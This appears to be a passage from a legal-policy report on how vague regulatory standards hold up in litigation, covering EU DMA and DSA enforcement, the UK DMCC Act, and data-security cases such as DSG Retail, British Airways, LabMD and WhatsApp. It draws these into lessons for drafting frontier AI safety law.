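Meta and Apple sued over their designations in the same month as ByteDance but without an expedited procedure, and they waited more than two and a half years for a ruling. Their cases show that a company can accept a threshold and still dispute what counts toward it.

Meta argued that Messenger was part of Facebook and that the Commission should not have counted people who use both. The General Court disagreed in June 2026, because Messenger has its own apps and people can use it without Facebook. Meta won on Marketplace, Facebook's section for buying and selling. On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta had limited how many listings each user could publish. This change removed the criterion the Commission had been using to identify business users, but the Commission relied on data from the previous three years and did not analyse the change's effect.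 According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), this was both an error of law and a failure to give adequate reasons.

The win had little practical effect because the Commission had already removed Marketplace from the list a year earlier, as Euronews noted. By the time it was removed, Marketplace had spent about a year under obligations that the Commission had not properly justified. This kind of harm is a consequence of a law that requires companies to comply first and litigate later. It is smaller than the harm competitors suffered in Google Shopping, but it falls on the regulated company.

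Apple argued that its app stores for phones, tablets, watches, computers and televisions were five separate services, and that only the iPhone store reached the thresholds. The judges held in July 2026 that they were a single service because all of them connect developers with users. Similarly, if a law covers AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a developer can ask whether the operations used to fine-tune a model, or to generate its training data, count toward the total.

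Apple had also tried to use its designation case to challenge the interoperability duty itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026) explains that the court refused to consider this because the duty was not the legal basis for the designation. In March 2025 the Commission issued two decisions specifying how Apple had to open iPhone features to competitors' devices, and Apple is contesting both. According to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025), Apple argues that the Commission exceeded its powers and breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when it imposed technical measures for Wi-Fi, audio switching and pairing. The Commission's power to specify measures therefore settles what "effective" means for a given feature, but it also gives the company a new decision to challenge.

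### The first fines

On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA, 13 months after opening its investigations. The same stage took more than six years in Google Shopping. Competitors suffered most during those years, so this is probably the most valuable time the DMA saves.

The Apple fine concerns the duty to let businesses promote their offers "free of charge". The Commission found that Apple had restricted developers from directing users to cheaper deals outside the App Store, and had not shown that the restrictions were objectively necessary and proportionate. Apple had also charged a fee on purchases that a user made within seven days of following a link out of an app. Displaying such a link costs a developer nothing, but the communication may not be "free of charge" if every resulting sale brings a charge. The wording is a clear rule for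 a company that simply bans links, but it became contestable once Apple allowed them on conditions.

Apple sued on 7 July 2025. It argues that the Commission "misinterpreted and misapplied" the law, infringed the company's rights of defence and had no legal basis for a fine, according to MLex's *Apple challenges DMA non-compliance fine at EU court* (2025).

Meta's case depends on what counts as a choice. Gatekeepers need consent before they combine a user's personal data across services, and people who refuse must get a less personalised but equivalent alternative. From November 2023, Meta let European users of Facebook and Instagram either accept personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) reports that the Commission did not regard this as the "specific choice" the law requires. According to Belga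 News Agency's *Meta appeals €200 million EU fine over data practices*, Meta replies that a 2023 judgment of the EU's highest court allowed subscriptions as an alternative. Meta has an arguable point, because that judgment did mention a fee. Meta also claims in its lawsuit that the Commission ignored the views of data protection authorities and refused it access to information, according to MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025).

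Each fine is about half a day of the company's worldwide revenue in 2024, although the DMA allows fines of up to 10% of yearly turnover. The law's interpretation matters more to both companies than the fines. If Apple wins, it may be able to charge developers more for years, and if Meta wins, it can return to a more profitable form of advertising.

Neither lawsuit suspended the duty to comply. Apple announced new terms for developers in June 2025, as the Commission's deadline expired, and Meta agreed to offer a choice with less personalised advertising from January 2026. But the obligations had applied since March 2024, so Apple kept its contested terms for more than a year and Meta kept some version of its model for nearly two. New terms also do not end the argument about whether compliance is effective. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, accused Apple in its *Complaint against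 Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025) of still obstructing competing app stores and denying them effective interoperability.

| Lawsuit | Main point in dispute | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, designation | How strong a rebuttal has to be | Dismissed July 2024; judgment on appeal awaited |
| Meta, designation | What counts as a separate service and as a business user | June 2026: Meta lost on Messenger and won on Marketplace |
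| Apple, designation | Whether five app stores are one service | Dismissed July 2026 |
| Apple, interoperability | Whether the Commission may dictate technical measures | No ruling reported |
| Apple, €500 million fine | Meaning of the duty to allow outside offers | No ruling reported |
| Meta, €200 million fine | Meaning of "specific choice" and of an equivalent service | No ruling reported |

The figures have held up well. In the designation cases, the companies disputed what to count and how to rebut the result, and they lost on everything except Marketplace. The cases that could narrow the DMA are about what its obligations mean, and the courts have hardly begun to decide them.

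### "Appropriate" or "proportionate"

The UK chose to keep case-by-case proof. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has to investigate whether a company has "substantial and entrenched market power" and a "position of strategic significance" in a digital activity. If the company has both, the CMA can designate it as having strategic market status and then write conduct requirements, which are rules tailored to that company. MPs and peers argued at length about what the CMA should have to show before imposing a requirement and how closely a tribunal should review its decisions.

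Under the bill the government introduced in April 2023, the CMA could impose a conduct requirement where it thought this "appropriate", and companies could challenge any decision, including a fine, only by judicial review. Critics wanted stronger protection for the companies, and according to LexBlog, suggestions during the Commons committee stage included full merits appeals, access to the CMA's files and an express right to address its decision-makers. The critics had a serious case, because the CMA would choose the companies, write the rules for each of them, decide whether they had broken the rules and set the fine, all with only a light check on its reasoning.

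The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee disagreed, concluding that the evidence clearly favoured judicial review (SCL, *Lord Communications and Digital Committee makes recommendations*). In October 2023 its chair, Baroness Stowell, warned Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in a letter that abandoning judicial review would create a power imbalance (Villegas, 2023, *House of Lords warns watering down Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill*). News publishers, who depend on Google and Meta for readers and advertising, agreed. Their trade body, the News Media Association, opposed both merits appeals and any compromise between the two standards (*NMA Welcomes Peers’ Recommendation To Maintain Judicial Review Standard For Appeals*). Smaller competitors had an interest in keeping judicial review because a large platform can keep its existing terms while litigation continues.

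The government amended the bill in November 2023. It kept judicial review for most decisions but gave companies a merits appeal against fines, and it replaced "appropriate" with "proportionate". It also loosened a defence for companies whose conduct benefits users. The original bill required the conduct to be "indispensable" to those benefits, and the government removed that word.

Replacing "appropriate" with "proportionate" in the statute gives companies more grounds to challenge an order. Suppose the CMA orders Google to show users a menu of search engines once a year. If the requirement only has to be appropriate, Google would more or less have to show in judicial review that no sensible regulator could have chosen it. If it has to be proportionate, Google can argue that showing the menu once, when someone sets up a phone, would achieve nearly as much with less disruption, and it can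 ask for evidence that the CMA considered this. English judges do not normally examine proportionality in judicial review unless something such as human rights law requires it, but a statute that demands proportionate measures requires it for every designated company.

Lord Faulks, a barrister who had chaired a government review of judicial review, led the resistance in the House of Lords. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate* (2024), he said that the government had kept judicial review "despite some heavy lobbying" by big tech, and asked why the adjective had changed so late. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted the CMA to be "unambiguously able to exercise its powers". A minister replied that the Commons amendments had added clarity and would ensure proportionate interventions, and that judicial review remained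 right for most decisions (Parallel Parliament). The exception for fines was justified by their size, which can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

On 11 March 2024 the Lords voted to reverse the government's changes. They restored the words "appropriate" and "indispensable" and judicial review for fines. They also gave ministers 40 days to approve or reject the CMA's guidance, so that a minister could not delay the regime by failing to act. In *Peers Move To Strengthen New Regime For Digital Markets* (2024), the News Media Association, which represents publishers, welcomed the votes as a way to stop platforms evading the law.

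The Commons then restored the word "proportionate", officially because "it is appropriate for the CMA to be required to act proportionately". Faulks told the Lords he did not know whether this reason was supposed to be a joke. He complained that big tech was getting "a special privilege not afforded to any other litigant", but withdrew his amendment "with considerable reluctance" (Parallel Parliament).

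The Act became law on 24 May 2024. Its text includes the word "proportionate" but not "indispensable". Companies can appeal fines on the merits, but they can challenge a designation, a conduct requirement or a finding that they broke one only through judicial review. Those decisions stay in force during the review unless the tribunal orders otherwise.

Large platforms therefore won a concession short of a full right of appeal, and its value is hard to tell until a tribunal has ruled. Under the Act, the test is whether the CMA considers a requirement proportionate, which leaves the first judgment to the regulator, and judges may be slow to replace it with their own. Faulks's fear was still reasonable, because a company with expert economists can propose a less burdensome alternative to almost any measure. The division between fines and other decisions is also not perfectly clean. A tribunal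 that decides afresh how large a fine should be will have to consider how serious the conduct was, and may end up close to reopening the question that judicial review was meant to protect.

Judicial review can also help a company through delay alone. In November 2022 the CMA opened an investigation of mobile browsers and cloud gaming under an older statute. Apple argued that the CMA had missed the statutory time limits, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal agreed in March 2023. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision in November 2023, as Slaughter and May's *Court of Appeal finds in favour of CMA cloud market investigation* reports. Apple lost, but the dispute stopped the investigation for most of a year, even though it concerned a deadline, a kind of provision that is supposed to leave little room for argument.

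### The telecoms reform of 2017

Parliament had narrowed appeals once before. Under the Communications Act 2003, telecoms companies could ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to decide on the merits whether the communications regulator, Ofcom, had been right. The Digital Economy Act 2017 required the tribunal to apply the principles of judicial review instead.

The change had less effect than its wording suggests. EU telecoms law required an appeal in which the merits of the case were "duly taken into account", and the UK had kept that requirement after leaving the EU. The tribunal held that it still had to meet this requirement. A minister described the result to the Lords in January 2024 as "judicial review-plus" (Parallel Parliament). He was opposing amendments that would have given digital platforms the same standard, so by then companies' supporters were asking for this halfway form of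 review.

It is much less clear whether the reform made telecoms appeals shorter or rarer, and the Lords debate included no figures on this. The experience shows that a legislature can't always narrow an appeal by changing one statute, because another body of law may still require judges to consider the merits.

### Designations without lawsuits

The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025, and later that month designated both Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. Each designation lasts five years. Google's senior competition director, Oliver Bethell, called the decision on mobile platforms "disappointing, disproportionate and unwarranted", PYMNTS reported. He was already invoking the standard of proportionality that the government had put into the Act, though to the press and not in court. Neither company appealed, according to *UK digital market intervention plans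 coming within weeks, Cardell says* (Menon, 2026).

In January 2026 the CMA proposed its first conduct requirements, for Google's search business. Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* notes that a designation does not oblige the CMA to impose any requirements, and the CMA chose not to impose any for app stores. In February it announced that Apple and Google had offered voluntary commitments, which its *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026) describes. The companies promised to review and rank apps in a "fair, objective and transparent" way and not to discriminate against apps that compete with their own. The CMA published Google's final commitments on 1 April.

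These promises are at least as vague as anything in the Act, and the CMA cannot fine a company for breaking them, as it could with a conduct requirement. If the promises fail, the CMA would have to impose a formal requirement, show that it is proportionate and defend it in the tribunal. The law firm Steptoe says in *The United Kingdom Competition and Markets Authority demurs from imposing conduct requirements* that the CMA obtained something, "albeit limited", without a protracted appeal.

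Judicial review may have discouraged lawsuits, since companies have less reason to sue when they cannot reopen the facts. But the CMA had also so far asked Apple and Google for little that was worth challenging in court, and the government had been pressing it since early 2025 to do more for economic growth. A regulator that expects a long argument about proportionality also has a reason to settle for less. The narrow right of appeal will be properly tested only when the CMA orders one of these companies to do something expensive.

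## Data protection cases on "appropriate" and "reasonable" conduct

The CMA has to defend its conduct requirements only in judicial review. Fines from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), are harder to defend because companies can appeal against them on the merits. Many of these cases are about whether an organisation took "appropriate" measures to keep personal data secure. That duty resembles those in AI safety law, because the organisation has to guard against an attack or accident that may never happen, and it could always have spent more on prevention.

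### What Article 32 requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. The main sentence of Article 32 uses the vague word "appropriate" three times. It requires organisations to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk", and it lists encryption and regular testing only "as appropriate". In choosing measures, organisations must consider "the state of the art, the costs of implementation" and what they use the data for.

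An organisation can support its case by following an approved code of conduct. In the EU, this counts as "an element by which to demonstrate compliance". The UK kept Article 32 after leaving the EU, but since August 2025 the British text, *Article 32 Security of processing*, has used the phrase "a means of demonstrating" compliance. Under either wording, an organisation that follows the code may still have to show that its security was good enough, so the code is not a safe harbour.

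In a case about Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's highest court explained how judges should apply Article 32. In July 2019 Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the agency's systems and that data on more than six million people had appeared online. Several hundred people sued, including a woman who asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that criminals would misuse her data. A Bulgarian court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

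In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the measures were inappropriate, which ruled out the simplest way of making Article 32 precise. The court reasoned that the GDPR aims to reduce the risk of a breach and does not expect organisations to eliminate it. A judge must first identify the risks, including their likelihood and severity, and then check whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art, the costs and the other criteria. Organisations have some discretion, but the judge must examine what they did and how well it worked, as well as what they intended.

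The court put the burden of proof on the organisation. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, and the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove that the security was inadequate. But the Bulgarian case concerned compensation, and a company facing a large fine could still argue that the regulator has to prove the infringement, as the Commission had to in Intel's case.

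The judges also held that a national court need not always order an expert report and must not treat a favourable one as conclusive. They listed the state of the art among the criteria without saying how to establish it, an omission that also matters where AI law uses the phrase. More than four years after the attack, the judges had settled how to assess the agency's security, but the Bulgarian courts still had to make the assessment.

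### DSG Retail's ten alleged failings

DSG Retail ran the British electronics chains Currys PC World and Dixons Travel. Between July 2017 and April 2018, attackers installed malware on about 5,300 of its tills and copied details of 5.6 million payment cards. They also accessed about 18.5 million other records, including names, addresses and failed credit checks. In January 2020 the ICO fined DSG £500,000, the maximum under the Data Protection Act 1998, which still governed the case. Like Article 32, the Act required "appropriate technical and organisational measures", and organisations had to consider "the state of technological development" and the cost of the measures.

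The ICO listed ten failings. DSG appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, where it argued that its security had been appropriate and that the ICO had judged it with hindsight. It also disputed whether any failing was "serious" or likely to cause "substantial" damage or distress. The hearing took seven days in November 2021, and the documents ran to 7,036 pages. The tribunal's decision, *DSG Retail Limited v The Information Commissioner* (2023), records that during the appeal the ICO dropped one allegation, admitted that its reasoning on two others was flawed and narrowed several more.

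The tribunal rejected seven of the remaining nine. Microsoft had recommended separating the tills from the rest of the network in a particular way, but few companies did so because it was complex and expensive. DSG's monitoring was at least as good as its expert witness would have expected from a retailer in 2017. The company had knowingly run outdated software on its tills, but only after consulting its security contractor and adding other protections.

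The ICO had also relied too heavily on a security test of two tills and a laptop. The testers had warned that it did not give an accurate picture of DSG's systems as a whole, and they had probably switched off the firewall that the ICO thought was missing. The European Commission had similarly read too much into its evidence in the Intel case. The ICO had not consulted outside experts before imposing the fine, and the tribunal suggested that it might have benefited from doing so.

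DSG lost on software updates and administrator passwords. After installing a 2014 Microsoft security update, users also had to delete old passwords stored on the network, and DSG's contractor had never done so. This was listed as a recurring problem in the results of the May 2017 test, and DSG's head of security strategy reported in November that the passwords were still there. The attackers very likely used one of them. DSG could not produce a risk assessment explaining why it had waited, so the tribunal refused to treat the delay as a reasonable exercise of judgment. In July 2022 the tribunal replaced the original fine with a £250,000 fine.

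The tribunal therefore gave DSG considerable latitude where the company could show that somebody competent had weighed the risk. A large AI developer could benefit from this approach because it can employ people to assess risks and record the reasons for each decision. That is partly what a safety law should encourage, but a regulator with fewer experts may then struggle to show that a well-documented decision was a bad one.

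### From "appropriate" to "personal data"

DSG also argued that it had no duty to protect card numbers from people who could not use them to identify anyone. For most cards, the attackers obtained only the long number and the expiry date, without the customer's name. DSG could often link a number to a customer through its own records, for example when it processed a refund, but a thief might not be able to.

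The First-tier Tribunal rejected this argument and said the two sides had spent an "arguably" disproportionate amount of effort on it. The same point decided the next two appeals. In September 2024 the Upper Tribunal agreed with DSG and ordered a new hearing before different judges. According to the Court of Appeal's *The Information Commissioner (appellant) v DSG Retail Ltd (respondent)* (2025), the Upper Tribunal also set aside the £250,000 penalty.

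Although the ICO lost, the Upper Tribunal confirmed that an organisation breaches its duty by failing to take appropriate precautions, even if no attack follows (ICO, *Information Commissioner seeks permission to appeal DSG Retail Ltd ruling*, 2024). An AI regulator would want the same reading of a duty to prevent catastrophes, because otherwise it could act only after one had happened.

In February 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on personal data, holding that an organisation must protect data it can link to a person, whoever might steal them. The court pointed out in *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2026) that, on DSG's reading, a company would have no duty to guard such data against ransomware. If criminals lock a hospital's files, patients suffer even if the criminals cannot tell whose files they are. Lord Justice Warby described the duty as one "to take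 proportionate steps to guard against risk" (quoted in Peykova, *DSG Retail Limited v Information Commissioner*, 2026). The case then went back to the First-tier Tribunal, with the size of the fine still undecided.

| Stage | Main term in dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ICO, January 2020 | "Appropriate" measures | £500,000 fine for ten failings |
| First-tier Tribunal, July 2022 | "Appropriate" measures; "personal data" | £250,000 fine for two failings |
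| Upper Tribunal, September 2024 | "Personal data" | DSG won, and the fine lapsed |
| Court of Appeal, February 2026 | "Personal data" | ICO won, and the case returned to the First-tier Tribunal |

"Personal data" is a defined term, and it had seemed much less open to dispute than "appropriate". A company that has lost on a standard can still challenge the definitions that determine when the standard applies. If an AI law requires "reasonable" precautions against "catastrophic risk", a developer can likewise dispute both what is reasonable and what counts as a catastrophic risk.

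DSG may have kept litigating because the finding of a breach could help customers sue. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* reports that a damages claim against DSG over its security was on hold until the tribunal ruled. The ICO put the number of people affected at 14 million or more, and if 1% of them received £500 each, DSG would owe at least £70 million. The £250,000 it saved was small by comparison. Its parent group had yearly sales of about £10 billion, and seven days of hearings with expert witnesses could easily have cost more than DSG saved.

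DSG did not cause all of the delay either. The First-tier Tribunal took more than seven months after the hearing to issue its decision, because the judge had other commitments and was ill. The ICO brought the last appeal. By the time the Court of Appeal ruled, the 1998 Act had been out of force for almost eight years, though the current law contains similar requirements. The ICO (2026) welcomed the judgment for restoring a clear interpretation of the duty to keep data secure.

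Smaller organisations can use the same right of appeal, with mixed results. In 2021, the pharmacy Doorstep Dispensaree persuaded the First-tier Tribunal to cut its fine from £275,000 to £92,000, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *First-tier Tribunal reduces DPA 2018 monetary penalty by 2/3rds* (2021). DPP Law, a law firm with five offices, lost its appeal against a £60,000 fine. *Law firm fails in appeal against £60k fine for major data breach* (Rose, 2026) describes how hackers used an old administrator account to steal sensitive details of 682 clients, which then appeared on the dark web. The account had unrestricted access to the firm's network, and the firm did not know its password.

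In November 2026 the tribunal upheld DPP Law's £60,000 fine and held that the firm's small size and limited IT staff did not make the failure less serious. DSG had lost on a similar failing, so its greater wealth may not have mattered much on that point. DSG's lawyers and experts helped more in defeating the other allegations.

DPP Law also argued about a fixed deadline. The GDPR requires organisations to report a breach "without undue delay" and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. DPP Law reported its breach 43 days after the attack. The firm called the delay a misjudgment, but the tribunal found it negligent. Even the 72-hour rule left some room for argument, but the firm reported too late for this to help.

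### British Airways before any appeal

A company can also get a fine reduced before the regulator imposes it. In 2018 attackers broke into British Airways' systems and diverted customers' payment details to a website they controlled. The ICO announced in July 2019 that it intended to fine the airline £183.4 million, or 1.5% of its worldwide turnover in 2017. In October 2020 it fined the airline £20 million.

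News reports often connected the reduction with the pandemic, which had grounded most of the airline's flights. The ICO's penalty notice gives a different picture:

| Step | Amount | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed fine, July 2019 | £183.4m | |
| New starting point | £30m | £153.4m |
| After mitigating factors, such as the airline's cooperation | £24m | £6m |
| After the effect of the pandemic | £20m | £4m |

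The pandemic therefore accounts for about 2% of the total reduction. Almost all of it came from the lower starting point. The ICO had based its proposal partly on an unpublished internal procedure that tied fines to turnover, which it stopped using after British Airways objected. The notice gives no figure for each reason the starting point was lowered, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reduction came from the airline's legal arguments and how much from the ICO's own reconsideration of the case.

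The GDPR requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", which gives a regulator very little to cite when a company challenges how it calculated a fine. The ICO also knew that British Airways could ask a tribunal to decide the amount afresh. The two sides extended the six-month legal deadline for imposing the fine, and the discussions took 15 months. British Airways then paid without appealing or admitting liability.

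The ICO did conclude that the airline had failed to take appropriate security measures, so the vague standard in Article 32 supported a finding of breach. The vagueness of the rules on fines hurt the ICO far more. The £163 million reduction in the fine was larger than Intel's saving in its second lawsuit, but a count of court cases would leave it out.

### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 32. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has instead relied on a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It treats failing to take reasonable care of personal data as unfair if the failure causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.

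LabMD was a small medical laboratory in Atlanta. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with information on about 9,300 patients. A security company found the file in 2008 and offered LabMD its services. After LabMD declined, the file eventually reached the FTC, which opened an investigation in 2010 and brought a complaint in 2013. Midpage's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* notes that the complaint listed general security failures. The FTC did not accuse LabMD of breaking a specific rule.

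The first dispute was about the word "likely". An FTC administrative judge dismissed the complaint in 2015 because the agency had not proved that consumers had suffered, or were likely to suffer, substantial injury. The FTC's commissioners overruled the judge in 2016. Paul Hastings' *11th Circuit to FTC* explains that the commissioners considered a practice potentially unfair if the possible injury was large, even if it was unlikely. AI regulators will probably have to make the same argument, since much of their work concerns unlikely but very large harms.

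The FTC's commissioners ordered LabMD to set up a "comprehensive information security program that is reasonably designed" to protect personal information, as Hunton's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Data Security Order* reports. LabMD had stopped operating in 2014 but still held patients' data. It asked the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to cancel the order, and the court suspended the order while the case was pending.

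In June 2018 the court ruled for LabMD. The judges assumed, without deciding, that the company's poor security had been an unfair practice. They still cancelled the FTC's order, because it did not tell LabMD to stop doing anything in particular and measured the new security programme against "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". To punish a company for disobeying such an order, the FTC would need clear and convincing evidence of a violation, and the judges thought the word "reasonable" was too vague for the agency ever to provide it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2018).

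Suppose the FTC had told a judge that LabMD's new programme was unreasonable because it lacked a certain kind of monitoring. The FTC's expert and LabMD's expert would disagree about whether the monitoring was essential or optional. The order does not mention monitoring, so the judge could not find a clear violation. Telling LabMD to install it would amount to writing a new order, and the next disagreement would require another. Judges would end up supervising the company's security in detail.

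Orrick's *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018) reports that the two sides' briefs spent only six pages on this point. A company that challenges a vague law on many grounds may win on one that neither side thought important, which makes the outcome hard for a regulator to predict.

### A standard as a finding and as a command

LabMD's victory left the standard of reasonable security in place. In 2015 a different appeals court had let the FTC sue the hotel company Wyndham over its data security, and held that Wyndham had fair notice that its conduct could break the law. A court can find a breach of such a standard because it is judging past conduct on known facts. It can consider what the company knew, what it did and what others were doing, as the tribunal did with DSG. An order governs future conduct, so the company has to know in advance what the order requires.

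Suppose a frontier developer skips a test for dangerous capabilities that it had planned and that its competitors routinely run. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the developer was careless. If the regulator then orders it to "test its models reasonably", the order adds almost nothing to the statute, and both sides can repeat the same argument over the next model. If the regulator instead orders it to run that test before each release and send in the results, a court can check whether the developer complied.

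Precise orders also have drawbacks. The test may be out of date within a year, so the regulator needs a quick way to revise the order. A developer can also more easily argue that a specific measure is unnecessary or too expensive, as Apple is contesting the technical measures that the European Commission specified under the DMA. But the dispute is then about one measure, and the developer knows what to do if it loses.

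Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides With LabMD in Challenge to FTC Data Security Enforcement* predicted that the LabMD ruling could lead the FTC to write more detailed orders. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote that the agency's orders had become more specific, and mentioned the ruling. New orders required particular safeguards, such as staff training and access controls, and yearly reports to the company's board. They usually also kept the general duty.

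The LabMD ruling is a limited precedent because it rests on American rules about enforcing orders and binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. However, a company can challenge an FTC order of this kind in any circuit where it does business, so one that operates nationwide can choose the Eleventh Circuit, which covers those three states.

LabMD was not a wealthy repeat player. It had closed years before it won, and a non-profit legal group had defended it without charge in the FTC's own proceedings. Other companies gained more from the ruling than LabMD did, because they could use it when negotiating with the FTC.

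### WhatsApp's right to sue

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, has spent most of its case arguing over whether an EU court would hear it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises most large American technology companies in the EU, began investigating in late 2018 whether WhatsApp had told people clearly enough how it used their data. The GDPR requires this information to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible".

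When a case affects people in several countries, the lead regulator must show its draft decision to the other national regulators. If they object and the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the heads of those regulators, settles the dispute with a binding decision. The Irish regulator had proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. In July 2021 the Board told it to find further infringements and reconsider the amount, and the Irish regulator then fined WhatsApp €225 million.

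One of the disagreements resembled DSG's. WhatsApp users can upload their phone contacts, including people who do not use the service. WhatsApp converted those people's numbers into shortened codes, and the Irish draft accepted that the codes were no longer personal data. The Board disagreed because WhatsApp could still link the codes to individuals.

WhatsApp challenged the fine in the Irish courts and also sued the Board in the EU's General Court in November 2021. The Board had addressed its decision to the national regulators, and under the EU treaties a company can challenge a decision addressed to somebody else only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to the company. In December 2022 the General Court dismissed the lawsuit as inadmissible because, in its view, only the final Irish decision directly affected WhatsApp.

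WhatsApp appealed, and on 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that the company could sue because the Board's decision was open to challenge and of direct concern to WhatsApp (*WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*, 2026). The court sent the case back to the General Court, which has to decide whether WhatsApp broke the GDPR (The Irish Times, *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine*, 2026). The two sides had spent more than four years litigating whether the decision directly concerned WhatsApp, and no EU judge had yet considered whether WhatsApp's explanations were clear.

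WhatsApp had a good reason to insist. The Board's decision had largely determined the outcome, and the company told The Irish Times that an "unelected authority" should be accountable to the EU courts. *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (Chrysostomides, 2026) explains that until 2026, companies could challenge only the national regulator's decision in a national court. A national court cannot annul an EU body's decision and has to refer the question to the Court of Justice, which also takes time.

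The EU legislature could have avoided most of this delay by stating in the GDPR which decisions a company may challenge, and where. Leaving that question to the treaties' general wording did not make the law more adaptable. The same question will arise under an AI law that divides decisions between national and central regulators, unless the legislature answers it in advance.

The delay has benefited WhatsApp financially. The Irish regulator cannot collect a fine while an appeal is pending, which helps explain why it had received only €17.5 million of the more than €4 billion in fines it had imposed, according to Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026). If WhatsApp earns 5% a year on the €225 million and owes no interest on the fine, a five-year delay reduces the cost of the fine by about €49 million in 2021 terms.

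WhatsApp, by contrast, replaced the contested privacy policy. The Irish regulator had also ordered it to improve its explanations within three months, and in November 2021 WhatsApp published a longer policy for European users. Five years later, the courts are still considering whether the old policy was clear enough.

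## Platform safety duties in the EU and the United Kingdom

Article 32 of the GDPR covers only the loss or misuse of personal data. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which became law in October 2022, makes the largest online platforms responsible for many kinds of harm, from unsafe toys to election interference. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 focuses on illegal content and harm to children. Like frontier AI laws, both acts require a company to assess the risks of its own product and then decide how far to reduce them. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which made it subject to the DSA's strictest duties, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

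### The duty to reduce systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires these companies to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks every year. These include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on human rights, elections, public health and children. Under Article 35, the companies must then adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find. The article lists possible measures, such as redesigning a feature or moderating content faster, but it does not specify how much is enough.

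Suppose strangers are sending unwanted messages to teenagers on a video app. The company could show teenagers a warning, switch off messages from strangers by default, or remove messaging for everyone under 18. The warning costs almost nothing but may not be effective. Removing messaging would be effective, but the company could call it disproportionate, because most teenagers use it to talk to friends. Article 35 does not specify which option the company must take, and the company holds nearly all the data on how often the messages lead to harm.

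Other duties in the DSA are much more specific. Article 39 requires a very large platform to keep a public archive of its advertisements, including who paid for each one, until a year after it last showed them. Article 40(12) requires it to give qualifying researchers access to data already public on the platform. An official can check compliance by searching the archive or reading the researchers' applications that the platform rejected. Even these duties are partly vague. The archive must be a "searchable and reliable tool", for example, and a company can dispute how many failed searches make it unreliable.

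### The first three fines

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover for breaking the DSA. By early December 2026 it had imposed three fines:

| Company and date | Fine | Duties the company broke | Length of investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025 | €120m | Deceptive design, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | 24 months |
| Temu, May 2026 | €200m | Risk assessment | 19 months |
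| AliExpress, July 2026 | €550m | Risk assessment and mitigation | 28 months |

X, formerly Twitter, sold the blue checkmarks that Twitter had once used to show that it had verified a user's identity. The European Commission found that the paid checkmarks deceived users and exposed them to impersonation scams (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). It also found X's advertising archive unreliable. Researchers who applied for data faced so many obstacles that they could not properly study systemic risks (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

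The online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress broke the vaguer duties. In preliminary findings from July 2025, the European Commission said that Temu had based its risk assessment on general industry information instead of details of its own marketplace. Test purchases had shown that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys. AliExpress had neither diligently assessed nor effectively reduced the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods, according to the Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

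### Whether regulators start with the easier duties

The fine on X suggests that regulators start with specific duties because these are easier to defend in court. The Commission also investigated X over illegal content and the manipulation of public debate, where it would have had to show that X's precautions were inadequate. It decided the questions about checkmarks, advertisements and data first and left the others open.

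The later fines make this explanation less convincing. Within eight months of fining X, the Commission had imposed two larger fines for breaches of the vague duties, without waiting for a court to rule on X's case. A regulator nervous about defending those duties might have waited. The investigation of AliExpress also started only three months after that of X. And the decision on X applied a standard as well as specific duties, because the ban on deceptive design protects users' ability to make "free and informed decisions".

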